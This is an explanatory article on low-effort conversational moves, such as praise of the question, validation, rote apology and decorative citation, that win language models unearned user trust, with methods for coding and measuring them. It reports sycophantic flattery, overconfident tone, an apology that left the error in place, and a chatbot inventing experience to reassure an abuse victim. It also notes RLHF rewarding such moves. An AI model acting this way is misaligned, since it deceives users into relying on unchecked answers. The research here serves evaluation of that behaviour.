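# Low-effort conversational moves that win unearned trust in language models

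## What makes trust in an answer unearned

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Besides information, their answers usually contain conversational moves, which are recognisable phrases or manners that someone could add or delete without changing the content of the answer. For example, a reply about a sore knee may start by repeating the complaint and remarking that it sounds frustrating. A move adds a few words at most, but it may make users readier to believe the answer. Most users cannot easily check the answer, since they asked because they did not know. Unearned trust is an increase in trust or reliance caused by a move that gives no evidence of whether the answer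 is correct.

Assistants pick up their manner in training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of web pages, books and code. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of example conversations with good replies. Next they collect preference data by having raters choose the better of two answers to the same question. They use this data to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer roughly as raters would. Finally, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some developers let another model do the rating, or reward answers that a program can check. But wherever raters' preferences affect the score, a phrase they like could earn reward on right and wrong answers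 alike.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The vocabulary comes from older research on autopilots and factory controls. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of that research, Lee and See defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They treated reliance as behaviour that follows from beliefs, attitudes and intentions, in that order, if circumstances allow. Often they don't, as when an operator trusts a machine but leaves it off because there is no time to engage it. People can also rely on a system they don't trust. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people rely on systems partly to save time or reduce their workload. Someone with a deadline can paste in a chatbot's answer while doubting it.

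An experimenter can record both trust and reliance. Trust is what users report believing about the model, usually on a rating scale, such as that it is reliable or means well. Reliance is what they do with an answer, chiefly whether they accept it. Trustworthiness is a property of the model and doesn't depend on what users think. For factual questions, it is mostly a matter of how often the model's answers are right.

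People can trust a system too much or too little. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the navigation system failed. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. In their terms, calibration is how well trust matches a system's capability, and resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. If a model is right 70% of the time and a user gives every answer a 70% chance of being right, the user's trust is perfectly calibrated on average but has no resolution, so the user can't tell which answers to reject.

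Trust can match a model's trustworthiness and still have the wrong cause. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) calls trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it and unwarranted when something else does. If a user believes a correct answer because its tone was kind, the trust is unwarranted even though the belief is true. The paper also argues that to trust a model to be correct, a user needs access to the patterns that separate its correct cases from its incorrect ones, not just a belief in its average accuracy. If two models are each right half the time, but one errs at random and the other errs on a recognisable kind of case, a user who knows that kind can make good use of the second.

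In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) apply the distinction to conversation. Factory operators get formal training and watch a machine perform before they depend on it, while chatbot users mostly get fluent text. Gulati and Oliver argue that these users treat fluency and apparent empathy as shortcuts for judging competence. They conclude that trust in chatbots is often higher, quicker to form and less well calibrated than trust in industrial machines. This conclusion is best read as a hypothesis, because their short position paper builds on earlier work and presents no new data.

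Defining unearned trust by its cause lets experimenters test for it by showing the same content with and without the conversational move and comparing what users believe and do. Users don't have to explain why they trusted an answer, which people do badly.

### When wording carries information

Wording can be evidence that an answer is right, and the strength of that evidence depends on the ratio between how often the wording appears in right answers and how often it appears in wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right and uses an assured tone in 60% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Hearing that tone should double the odds that an answer is right, from 7:3 to 14:3, which is a probability of about 82%. If the model also opens 30% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones with "great question", that phrase alone leaves the odds at 7:3, and any trust it adds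 is unearned.

The standard explanation in economics for why good sources would use some wording more often than bad ones goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets. A signal is informative when it is harder for a bad source to send than for a good one. If a strong applicant can write a convincing letter in an hour and a weak one would need a week, most weak applicants won't bother, so the employer can use the letter to tell them apart. If both need only ten seconds, both will send one and the employer learns nothing from it.

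Written applications used to pass this test. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com fitted the job postings. Before language models were in wide use, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as a bid $26 lower, where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to pay for tailoring, because it predicted effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted completion. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without this signal, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

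Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints, papers posted before peer review. More complex prose went with a higher chance of later publication among papers written without a model's help, but with a lower chance among those their detector flagged as model-assisted. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. The detector is imperfect and covers only abstracts, and publication is a rough proxy for quality. The result therefore doesn't establish that models caused the change, but it is evidence against judging a paper by its polish.

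Writing can still be informative when it takes little effort to produce. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) treats the quality of a pitch as the sum of the sender's effort, the sender's expertise, a boost from AI and some noise. If AI helps weak senders about as much as strong ones, or somewhat more, pitches become more alike and evaluators make more mistakes. Evaluators do better when AI helps experts far more than everyone else, because the differences between pitches grow. In experiments with employers and start-up investors, access to ChatGPT raised screening errors by 4% to 9% on average, but it made evaluators more accurate about senders from non-English-speaking countries, where experts gained the most.

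All of this concerns people who use a model to write to other people. The reader of a chatbot's answer is in a simpler and probably worse position. A fluent page about tax law used to suggest that its author had spent time on the subject. A model can write that page just as easily when the law in it is invented, but readers still judge it by habits they formed reading human authors. Cowgill and colleagues' exception also applies here, though. No phrase is inherently uninformative, so an evaluator has to count how often a given model uses it in right and wrong answers.

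### ELIZA and social responses to computers

People responded to such wording long before there was any competence behind it. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program of that name that held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist, mainly by restating what the user had said. The program scanned each sentence for keywords, picked the one with the highest rank and applied a rule attached to it. One rule looked for "you" followed at some distance by "me". Given "It seems that you hate me", it put the verb "hate" into a stock frame to produce "What makes you think I hate you". When a sentence had no keyword, the program used a filler such as "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark. The same cutting and pasting produced its sympathetic reply to a user who reported being depressed, "I am sorry to hear you are depressed".

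Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the role of a therapist because a therapist can ask about boats without seeming ignorant of them. The speaker assumes the question has a purpose and still feels heard. Weizenbaum reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that the program was not human. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* adds that users confided personal problems to it, and that their sense of intimacy survived an explanation of how it worked. It also reports that Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room while she used it. This evidence is anecdotal, and nobody compared ELIZA with a version that lacked reflection. The program also worked best with users who had first been told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist. Weizenbaum nonetheless thought it showed how easily a machine can keep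 up an illusion of understanding, "hence perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility". An experiment on conversational moves has to test whether a program that seems to understand also seems worth believing.

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues turned such observations into a theory, "computers are social actors", which holds that people automatically apply social rules to machines. In their 1994 politeness experiment, a desktop computer tutored students and praised its own teaching. The students then rated it, either on that computer or on an identical one next door. They gave higher ratings when they answered on the computer they were judging, 5.6 against 4.5 out of 10. Afterwards they denied having been polite, according to the review *Mobile Health Interventions*. Another review, *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, reports a related finding that users prefer computers that flatter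 them.

The politeness study had ten people in each group, and its result has not held up for desktop computers. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 participants and found 5.7 in both conditions. Perhaps people are polite only to machines that are new to them, as Heyselaar suggests, in which case responses to chatbots may fade too. Or perhaps participants assumed that the two computers shared data and were polite to both. The original machine also avoided the word "I" and any hint of emotion, while today's assistants use both freely. The theory gives a reason to expect social responses to a language model, but measuring the size of any effect requires tests on current systems. Social roles like the one Weizenbaum's script played also raise a more conceptual concern. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2025), in *Social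 Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models*, argue that users assign chatbots roles that their technical abilities do not justify, and they count unwarranted trust among the risks.

### Measuring the effect

In a hypothetical case, users see 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones and accept or reject each. They do this twice with the same content, once in plain wording and once with a conversational move added. The counts stand for true rates, with no sampling error.

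| | Plain wording | With the move |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Acceptance overall | 60% | 74% |
| Discrimination | 40 points | 28 points |
| Correct decisions | 70% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.29 | −0.71 |

With the move, users accepted 8 more right answers and 20 more wrong ones. A developer who tracks acceptance sees a 14-point improvement, but discrimination, the difference between the two acceptance rates, fell from 40 points to 28. Correct decisions, meaning right answers accepted plus wrong answers rejected, fell from 140 out of 200 to 128.

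Discrimination is close to what decision-making researchers call appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of it as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. Over-reliance then means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Raw acceptance is also an imprecise measure of reliance because it includes users who already held the same view as the AI. Where the data allow, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) addresses this by counting only cases in which a person's first decision differed from the AI's, and calculating acceptance separately for correct and incorrect advice.

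The last two rows of the table come from signal detection theory, a standard way of separating how well people tell two things apart from how willing they are to say yes. Imagine that every answer leaves the user with an impression of soundness, somewhere on a scale. Right answers make a better impression on average, but the two bell curves overlap. The user accepts whatever lands above some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in units of their common spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. Zero is neutral, and a negative value means that the user accepts readily. With H for the share of right answers accepted and F for the share of wrong ones:

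d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With plain wording, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25, so d′ is 1.09 and c is −0.29. With the move, z(0.88) is 1.17 and z(0.60) is 0.25, so d′ drops to 0.92 and c to −0.71.

The extra arithmetic is useful because discrimination in percentage points can fall even when users are as perceptive as before. If the move had only loosened the cut-off and left d′ at 1.09, users who accepted 60 wrong answers would have accepted about 91 right ones, and discrimination would have been 31 points. By this estimate, about 9 of the 12 lost points come from greater willingness to accept answers and about 3 from a poorer ability to tell right from wrong. Loosening might come from general goodwill towards the assistant, while a loss of sensitivity suggests that the move drew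 attention away from the content or improved the appearance of wrong answers more than that of right ones. The split assumes that both curves have the same shape and spread, which may not be true of real data.

### When the model is mostly right

Half the answers in the invented test were wrong, and few people would use an assistant that inaccurate. If 90% of answers were right and the acceptance rates stayed the same, the move would raise correct decisions from 78% to about 83%. It would still lead users to accept more wrong answers, but the additional right answers they accepted would outnumber them. The move increases correct decisions only when the assistant's accuracy is above about 71%, and reduces them below that.

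In signal detection theory, whether a push towards acceptance helps users depends on how often the answers are right. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and half the answers are right, the best criterion is neutral (0), and users given plain wording, at −0.29, are already slightly too willing to accept. If three quarters are right, the best criterion for someone with a d′ of 1.09 is about −1.0, so the same users are too suspicious and a push towards acceptance helps them.

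*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a case of this, though the study varied the interface, not conversational wording. The AI's advice was correct on 75% of trials. Between two of the conditions, the share of correct advice that participants followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, and the share of incorrect advice they followed rose from 56.2% to 64.6%. They told good advice from bad about equally well in both conditions, following correct advice roughly 12 points more often than incorrect advice. Correct decisions still rose from about 62% to 67%, because participants followed the AI more often and its advice was usually right.

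A rise in trust is therefore not a fault in itself. It can still be unearned, because the definition depends on what caused the rise, not on whether it did harm. The benefit also depends on the model's accuracy and disappears on any topic where the model does worse, and users can't tell from a friendly phrase that they have reached such a topic. The two kinds of mistake also usually do different amounts of harm. If accepting a wrong answer does three times the harm of rejecting a right one, as it easily might with a drug dose, the move in the example helps users only when the model is right more than 88% of the time.

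## Finding the moves in a transcript

Evaluators have to find a move in real answers before they can measure what it does to users, and it often appears in the same sentence as something useful. The table describes twelve common moves, and its last column gives wording that would deserve the trust each move invites. All the sample sentences are hypothetical.

| Move | Definition | Sample | What the user may infer | Earned version |
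|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection of content | Restates the user's facts or request | "So you want to know your net income." | It understood me, so the answer fits | "I'm reading 'net' as after tax. If you meant something else, this figure is wrong." |
| Reflection of feeling | Names the user's emotion | "It sounds like you're scared of the scan." | It cares about me, so its advice is good for me | "Since closed scanners scare you, ask for an open one." |
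| Mirroring | Copies the user's vocabulary or style | "lol yeah, squiggly brackets are the worst" | It thinks the way I do | "The 'squiggly bracket' you mention is called a brace." |
| Praise of the question | Calls the question good or clever | "Great question!" | I'm on the right track, and it can judge | "You were right to ask about ibuprofen, because it raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin." |
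| Validation | Treats a feeling, view or choice as normal or justified | "That's completely understandable." | My reading of the situation is correct | "Most new parents sleep badly, so poor sleep alone doesn't suggest illness." |
| Hedged empathy | Offers sympathy with a qualification | "I can't know how this feels, but it sounds very hard." | It admits its limits, so it is honest elsewhere | "I can't tell from text whether you're in danger. Are you safe now?" |
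| Assertive phrasing | Keeps a sure tone whatever the chance of being right | "This is definitely a software fault." | It has good grounds | "It's probably software, because the fault disappears in safe mode." |
| Blanket disclaimer | Gives a warning that would fit any answer | "I'm an AI and can make mistakes." | It would have told me about a real problem | "I'm unsure of the dose for children. Check that with a pharmacist." |
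| Claim of candour | Announces honesty | "To be honest, the code is fine." | It is telling me something it could have hidden | "I haven't run this code." |
| Apology without correction | Says sorry and leaves the error in place | "I apologise for the confusion." | The error is gone | "I used the wrong tax year. The corrected total is £412." |
| Decorative structure | Adds headings or lists that match no order in the content | "Five key factors to consider:" | It has covered everything | Numbered steps that the user must take in that order |
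| Decorative citation | Mentions evidence that the user can't check | "Studies show that this works." | Research supports the claim | A named source that the user can open and that supports the claim |

The versions of these moves that earn trust give the user something to check, correct or act on. For example, a user can check whether a statement about ibuprofen and warfarin is true, which isn't possible with "Great question!"

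### Moves in real conversations

Most of these moves appear in ordinary use. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) followed 24 adults who used chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for emotional support at least once a week. They kept diaries for two weeks, gave interviews and shared 75 chat transcripts. One researcher read the transcripts for recurring patterns, and the whole team then revised the resulting themes.

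The chatbot reflected feelings back to 14 participants with openings such as "It sounds like you're going through..." and "I hear you". It told 15 that their feelings were "completely normal", "totally understandable" or something similar, and it complimented 16. With 10 participants, it adopted names or a style they liked. It called one "mate" and another "brother", and when a user opened a message with "lol" in brackets, it opened its reply with "LOL" in brackets. It gave 11 participants advice in an assertive tone, including an "Objective Evaluation" and something it claimed to put "with extreme precision".

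The chatbots' messages averaged 266 words and the users' 38, partly because the chatbots often wrote long lists. Some participants disliked the lists, so decorative structure doesn't always impress people. Eleven participants came to trust a chatbot partly by checking what it told them, for example against what a doctor had said, and one liked being able to "ask for references". But asking for a reference gives users no reason to trust a chatbot unless they also open it.

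Some recurring phrases don't fit the table. Twelve participants received repeated reminders that the chatbot was available, such as "I'll always be here for you", and eight saw it claim presence or feelings, as in "I feel this in my bones". Someone evaluating companion chatbots would want labels for both.

Volpato and colleagues counted participants rather than phrases, so their figures don't show how often a chatbot made each move. The participants were volunteers, most of them young and living in the UK, and they chose which chats to upload. The study also didn't compare answers with and without a move, so it is better evidence of what the moves look like than of how they affect users.

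### Moves that are harder to classify

A restatement can expose a misunderstanding. If someone asks about hotels in Paris and the reply begins "For your trip to Paris, Texas", the user can correct it at once. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) sorts therapists' turns into ten functions, and the one that covers restating and validating appeared in 57% of the human therapists' turns. Under the paper's rules, a restatement that also asks whether it is accurate is also labeled a question. One that adds a cause or motive the person hasn't mentioned is labeled an interpretation, which could be wrong. The same rules suit chatbots. A plain restatement is a candidate for deletion, but one that asks for correction or reveals an assumption is useful.

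Repetition can also help a user who is lost. In *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), a friendly navigation chatbot repeated its instructions when people seemed confused, and its users reached the right place more often than users of a curt chatbot. The friendly chatbot also offered encouragement and small talk, so repetition may not be why its users did better.

Another difficulty with sympathy is that it may be what the user came for. Someone who writes after a funeral may want only company, and deleting the sympathy from the reply would leave nothing. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people's judgements of empathy and of sycophancy tend to go together, so a coder's general impression is a poor guide. Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating the user beyond what the facts or merits support. The rest of the reply is a more useful guide. If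 it also recommends stopping a medicine, the kind words may lend that advice unearned credibility.

With praise, the difficulty is deciding how much the user deserves. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, define praise as a positive evaluation of a user's attributes, performance or products. "I understand why you feel that way" is validation under this definition, because it evaluates nothing. Congratulations on a simple sum may suit a five-year-old and be excessive for an engineer, so they compare the praise in a reply, P, with the praise that the context warrants, W:

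W = α · σ(β₀ + β₁(V − E))

excess praise = max(0, P − W)

V is the quality of the user's contribution and E is the quality expected from that person, both between 0 and 1. The S-shaped function σ makes W rise as the user beats expectations but keeps it below a ceiling, α. Vennemeyer and colleagues fitted the constants to human judgements, separately for praise of the person, the effort and the result. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, W rose from 0.04 in the interactions that warranted least praise to 8.12 in those that warranted most. The praise the model gave stayed between 0.43 and 1.87, so a compliment from it was weak evidence that the work was good.

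Readers also need to compare an apology with what happened to the claim. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models questions and challenged every answer, with objections ranging from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". The models apologised in 33% of 32,340 replies, and 59% of the replies with apologies kept the original claim. Keeping it was often correct, since about 96% of the first answers to the factual questions were right and most apologies there had no error to correct. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes the opposite failure, in which ChatGPT kept apologising for "the confusion" while its fixes for a student's program kept failing.

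*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) uses "rote apology" to mean one that is entirely scripted and follows automatically from some trigger. It contrasts this with a fuller apology that acknowledges the facts and accepts responsibility. An evaluator only needs to check whether the model corrected its error, since an apology can accept responsibility and still leave the user with the wrong number.

Disclaimers and citations can be empty or useful. When challenged on their advice, the models Alnasser and colleagues tested deferred to an outside expert or source in 57% of replies about health and 49% about law, but in far fewer about politics or religion. The researchers suggest that the difference depends more on whether an obvious professional exists than on the stakes. If so, "See a doctor" may show only that the question was medical. It becomes useful when the answer explains what the doctor should examine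 and how soon.

*Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) separates words that strengthen or weaken a claim from evidential markers, which show where information came from. "Two recent studies demonstrate that" is an evidential marker even if nobody could trace the studies. Alnasser and colleagues therefore coded appeals to unnamed authority separately from named sources, which appeared in only 12% of replies. Their models had no search tools, so they must have produced those names from memory. A coder still has to check that a cited source exists and supports the claim.

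### A coding procedure

The coder runs two checks on a suspected move, one based on the definition of a move and the other on the definition of unearned trust. The coder first deletes the suspected move and checks whether the response loses any content, then imagines that the answer was wrong and checks whether the wording would have been different.

1. Split the answer into sentences, and split a sentence further where its clauses do different jobs.
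2. Label each piece by its function, which may be an answer, a reason, a warning, a question or one of the moves.
3. Delete the moves and check whether the answer has lost a claim, a reason or a warning about this case. Restore any piece that carried one.
4. Ask of each piece whether it would read the same if the answer were wrong.

The most detailed guide to the first step comes from Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*. They coded replies to people seeking support on Reddit. One reply from GPT-4 Turbo began "I'm really sorry to hear that" and, in the same sentence, described the user's rage while playing a game. They labelled the opening an emotional expression and the rest a paraphrase. Similarly, when "it's great that" introduces a description of what the user did, the phrase is praise and the description is a paraphrase.

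A search for stock phrases cannot replace labelling moves by their function. In a check reported in *MATE* (2025), people found 51 expressions of agreement that a word list had missed, and rejected only 9 that it had flagged. Phrases also change when developers act against them. *Comparing system prompts across Claude versions* (2025) quotes an instruction from Anthropic, Claude's developer, never to open by calling a question "good, great, fascinating" or the like. More recent instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, tell Claude to avoid "genuinely" and "honestly" on the grounds that it is honest by default. A model could follow both instructions and still write "You've spotted the central issue", which serves the same purpose as "great question".

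A coder can't apply the deletion check directly to a manner of writing, such as a confident tone, because there is no separate phrase to delete. Instead, the coder rewrites the passage plainly, changing "this is definitely a software fault" to "this may be a software fault", and then looks for evidence in the answer that justified the stronger wording. The coder also replaces slang with neutral words and turns a list into a paragraph. If the paragraph no longer shows which step comes first, the list was useful.

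Deleting a reassuring sentence sometimes shows that it makes a factual claim. One participant in *Generative Confidants* worried that an abusive relative would find them. The chatbot claimed to have seen many people in that situation, "none of which have been found or harassed by their abusers". Deleting this sentence removes a statement about the participant's safety, so it isn't a harmless addition. The statement needs fact-checking, and the chatbot invented the experience it cites.

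For the "same if wrong" check, it helps to write out a plausible wrong answer and put the piece next to it. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) similarly defines sycophantic praise as exaggerated praise of the user whether or not the user's claim is correct. The check can't show whether a particular model uses a word such as "definitely" mostly when it is right. That requires counting the word across many right and wrong answers, and a single transcript can only suggest which phrases to count.

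### A coded exchange

In an invented exchange, a user has left a pot of cooked rice on the counter overnight. The user is "gutted" because the rice was for their daughter's party, and asks whether frying it until piping hot will make it safe. The assistant's answer splits into eleven consecutive pieces.

| Piece | Label | Lost if deleted | Same if the answer were wrong? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
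| "Great question!" | Praise of the question | Nothing | Yes | No |
| "So you left cooked rice out overnight and want to know if frying will make it safe." | Reflection of content | Nothing | Yes | No |
| "You must be gutted, with the party so close." | Reflection of feeling, with mirroring | Some comfort | Yes | No |
| "Anyone would be." | Validation | Some comfort | Yes | No |
| "To be honest," | Claim of candour | Nothing | Yes | No |
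| "you should throw it away." | Answer | The answer | No | Yes |
| "Experts agree on this." | Decorative citation | Nothing the user can check | Yes | No |
| "Bacteria can grow in rice overnight and leave a toxin that frying doesn't destroy." | Reason | The reason | No | Yes |
| "I'm assuming it sat at room temperature, not in a rice cooker that kept it hot." | Restatement that reveals an assumption | A condition of the answer | No, if the error is a misreading | Yes |
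| "If anyone has eaten some and can't stop vomiting, call a doctor." | Specific warning | The warning | Yes | Yes |
| "I'm only an AI, so please check with a professional." | Blanket disclaimer | Nothing about rice | Yes | No |

Four pieces remain, with 47 of the original 95 words. A plausible wrong answer is that frying makes the rice safe because heat kills bacteria, and all seven deleted pieces could accompany it unchanged. One of them, "Experts agree on this", happens to be true here but gives no names.

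Two of the pieces restate the situation. The first can be cut because it only repeats what the user wrote, but the second should stay because it mentions a possibility that the user left out and could correct. The warning about vomiting would also read the same if the advice about frying were wrong, so it is no reason to believe that advice, but it stays because someone may need it. A developer might keep the sympathy too, since the user mentioned being upset, as long as nobody counts it as evidence that the advice is right.

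### Agreement between coders

If two people code the same transcript and produce different counts, the counts may reflect the coder more than the model. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pieces that both coders label alike, but it flatters them when a label is rare. Suppose that each coder marks 10% of sentences as praise. Even if they did so at random, they would agree on 82% of sentences, mostly by both leaving them unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

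κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these coders actually agree on 90% of sentences, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale and allows more than two coders. The correction for chance can be large. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three coders agreed 81% of the time on whether the user's message contained a relevant cue, but alpha was only 0.46.

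Coders agree most on conspicuous wording. In the study by Alnasser and colleagues, agreement between two coders was 0.91 on whether a reply apologised, but only 0.54 on what happened to the original claim. Much of that disagreement was over degree. Agreement rose to 0.67 when the researchers merged the four categories into two, keeping the claim (even in softened form) and dropping it. An evaluator who only needs to know whether an apology came with a correction can use these two categories.

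Coders find it hard to label agreement with the user consistently. The two coders for *MATE* had a consistency score of 0.86 on formulaic transitions but 0.40 on markers of agreement. "Right" can mean "you are correct" or merely "let's continue", and a coder has to guess which. Coders can be even less consistent when they judge a move's purpose. The five psychologists who labelled therapy transcripts for Baldo and colleagues scored 0.71 on questions and 0.65 on restating and validating, but 0.19 on support for change, which covers encouraging a client's readiness or hope. Some of these labels were rare, which tends to lower the score. The psychologists were also less consistent overall on sessions that a model had conducted in its own style (0.52) than on human ones (0.63), so coders of chatbots should practise on chatbot text.

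People who disagree about praise are often applying different standards. In *Sycophantic Praise*, the researchers who developed the measure had an agreement score of 0.74 on whether praise was excessive. Two experienced schoolteachers, who were given only a definition of praise, scored 0.58 with each other and averaged 0.45 with the researchers. More training might bring the teachers' judgements closer to the researchers', but that would not prove the researchers' standard right. It is safer to record whether praise is present separately from whether it is excessive, so that readers who disagree with the second judgement can still use the first.

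Two codebooks can label the same sentence differently, even when the coders using each one agree. "You must be terrified" is a paraphrase under the rules of Gueorguieva and colleagues, but if the user never mentioned fear, Baldo and colleagues' rules would probably make it an interpretation. Baldo and colleagues count compliments on an idea as shared understanding, while Vennemeyer and colleagues count them as praise. An evaluator therefore can't compare totals from different studies without checking the definitions.

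Written rules and practice help coders agree. Gueorguieva and colleagues' three coders revised their codebook over several rounds before reaching an agreement alpha of 0.78 on 787 sentences. Even so, turning one coder's sequence of about 10.6 labels into another's took 3.7 changes on average. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) later used 3,164 sentences from this hand-coded collection to build a program that applies the labels automatically, so any errors or disputed labels in the collection could carry over into the program's counts.

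## What reflection and mirroring do to users

In one small experiment, people trusted an answer more when it repeated the question's words. Chiesurin, Dimakopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *The Dangers of trusting Stochastic Parrots*, showed annotators a conversation that ended in a question and two possible answers, and asked which answer they trusted more. The researchers had edited each pair so that one answer repeated many of the question's words and the other few. Annotators chose the more repetitive answer 58% of the time, the other 32% and neither 10%. There were 15 pairs, each judged 20 times. The study used GPT-3, which is now many generations old, but the trust test was more about readers than models.

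### Measuring repeated words

Chiesurin and colleagues measured repetition by counting shared words. Recall is the share of the question's words that reappear in the answer, and precision is the share of the answer's words that come from the question. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the question is "Who wrote the opera Carmen?" and the answer is "Georges Bizet wrote the opera Carmen," the answer repeats four of the question's five words, so recall is 0.80. Those four words make up two thirds of the answer, so precision is 0.67 and F1 is 0.73. The answer "Georges Bizet" scores 0 on all three. In the trust test, a recall of 0.5 separated high repetition from low.

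The wrong answer "Jules Massenet wrote the opera Carmen" also has a recall of 0.80, so the score does not measure correctness. It also misses paraphrase: "It was composed by Georges Bizet" scores 0, although it answers the question just as directly. Precision falls as an answer gets longer, so recall is more useful for a chatbot that writes several paragraphs. But a long reply will also contain words like "the" by chance, so an evaluator should compare replies of similar length.

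Repeating the question can also inflate an answer's automatic score. A common scoring method counts the words an answer shares with its source, which often contains words from the question. When Chiesurin and colleagues removed the question's words before counting, the score of a repetitive GPT-3 system fell by 5.8 points, while a less repetitive system's score fell by 2.3.

### What the trust test leaves open

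The trust test used only faithful answers, meaning answers that addressed the question and that the source passage supported, and the researchers told participants this. Because the test included no wrong answers, the 58% figure can't show whether repetition makes people accept more wrong answers or makes them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants who knew that both answers were sound may have treated "which do you trust more?" as "which do you prefer?"

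The same annotators also trusted full sentences more than fragments (66% against 26%) and answers without pronouns more than answers with them (49% against 31%). All three results may reflect one preference for answers that make sense on their own, since it's hard to turn a fragment such as "Georges Bizet" into a sentence without borrowing words from the question. The results are also less certain than 300 judgements would usually make them, because the judgements cover only 15 pairs and the whole trust study had 38 annotators.

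In a separate task, annotators saw the source passage and two answers, and picked the answer they preferred, both, or neither. One answer always came from a system fine-tuned for this kind of question. The other came from GPT-3 with retrieved documents (the "open-book" system), GPT-3 alone, or a person.

| Source of the answer | Question's words repeated (recall) | Faithful answers | Preferred, against the fine-tuned system |
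|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned system | 8.7% | 57.8% | n/a |
| Open-book GPT-3 | 37.0% | 39.6% | 70% v 33% |
| GPT-3 alone | 38.0% | 22.0% | 45% v 43% |
| Human | 10.8% | 93.0% | 74% v 46% |

Of the open-book GPT-3 answers that annotators preferred, 48% were unfaithful. Chiesurin and colleagues take this as support for the idea that repetition sways people and often lets them skip judging accuracy, but their own numbers make that doubtful. GPT-3 on its own repeated the question just as much and only tied with the fine-tuned system, while the human answers repeated very little and won easily. Annotators weren't ignoring accuracy either. About 60% of open-book GPT-3's answers were unfaithful in the researchers' earlier check, so if the preference task had a similar mix, annotators picked unfaithful answers less often than they would have at random. The 48% is poor evidence about reflection,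 though it is still alarming because the annotators had the passage in front of them.

### Copying the user's style

Tests of chatbots that match the user's style have had mixed results. Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, cite earlier studies in which matching made a task feel like less work or made the chatbot seem more trustworthy, particularly to users with a considerate, less involved way of talking. Their own experiment found the opposite. In it, 162 American adults chatted with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. About half used a chatbot with a fixed instruction to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". For the others, a program analysed the user's last five messages before each reply and wrote a new style instruction, such as to be casual and social.

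Participants found the adaptive chatbot less satisfying than the fixed one, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations (d = 0.35). They also thought it adapted to them less, rating it 3.74 out of 5 against 4.14 for the fixed one (d = 0.48). The difference in trust was not quite statistically significant (p = .056, when the usual threshold is .05).

To check what the program had done, Brandt and Wang used language style matching, which compares how often two speakers use small grammatical words such as pronouns, articles and prepositions. For each category,

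style matching = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

where a and b are the two speakers' rates of use. If 10% of a user's words are personal pronouns and 6% of the chatbot's are, the score is 1 − 4/16, or 0.75. The final score is the average over nine categories.

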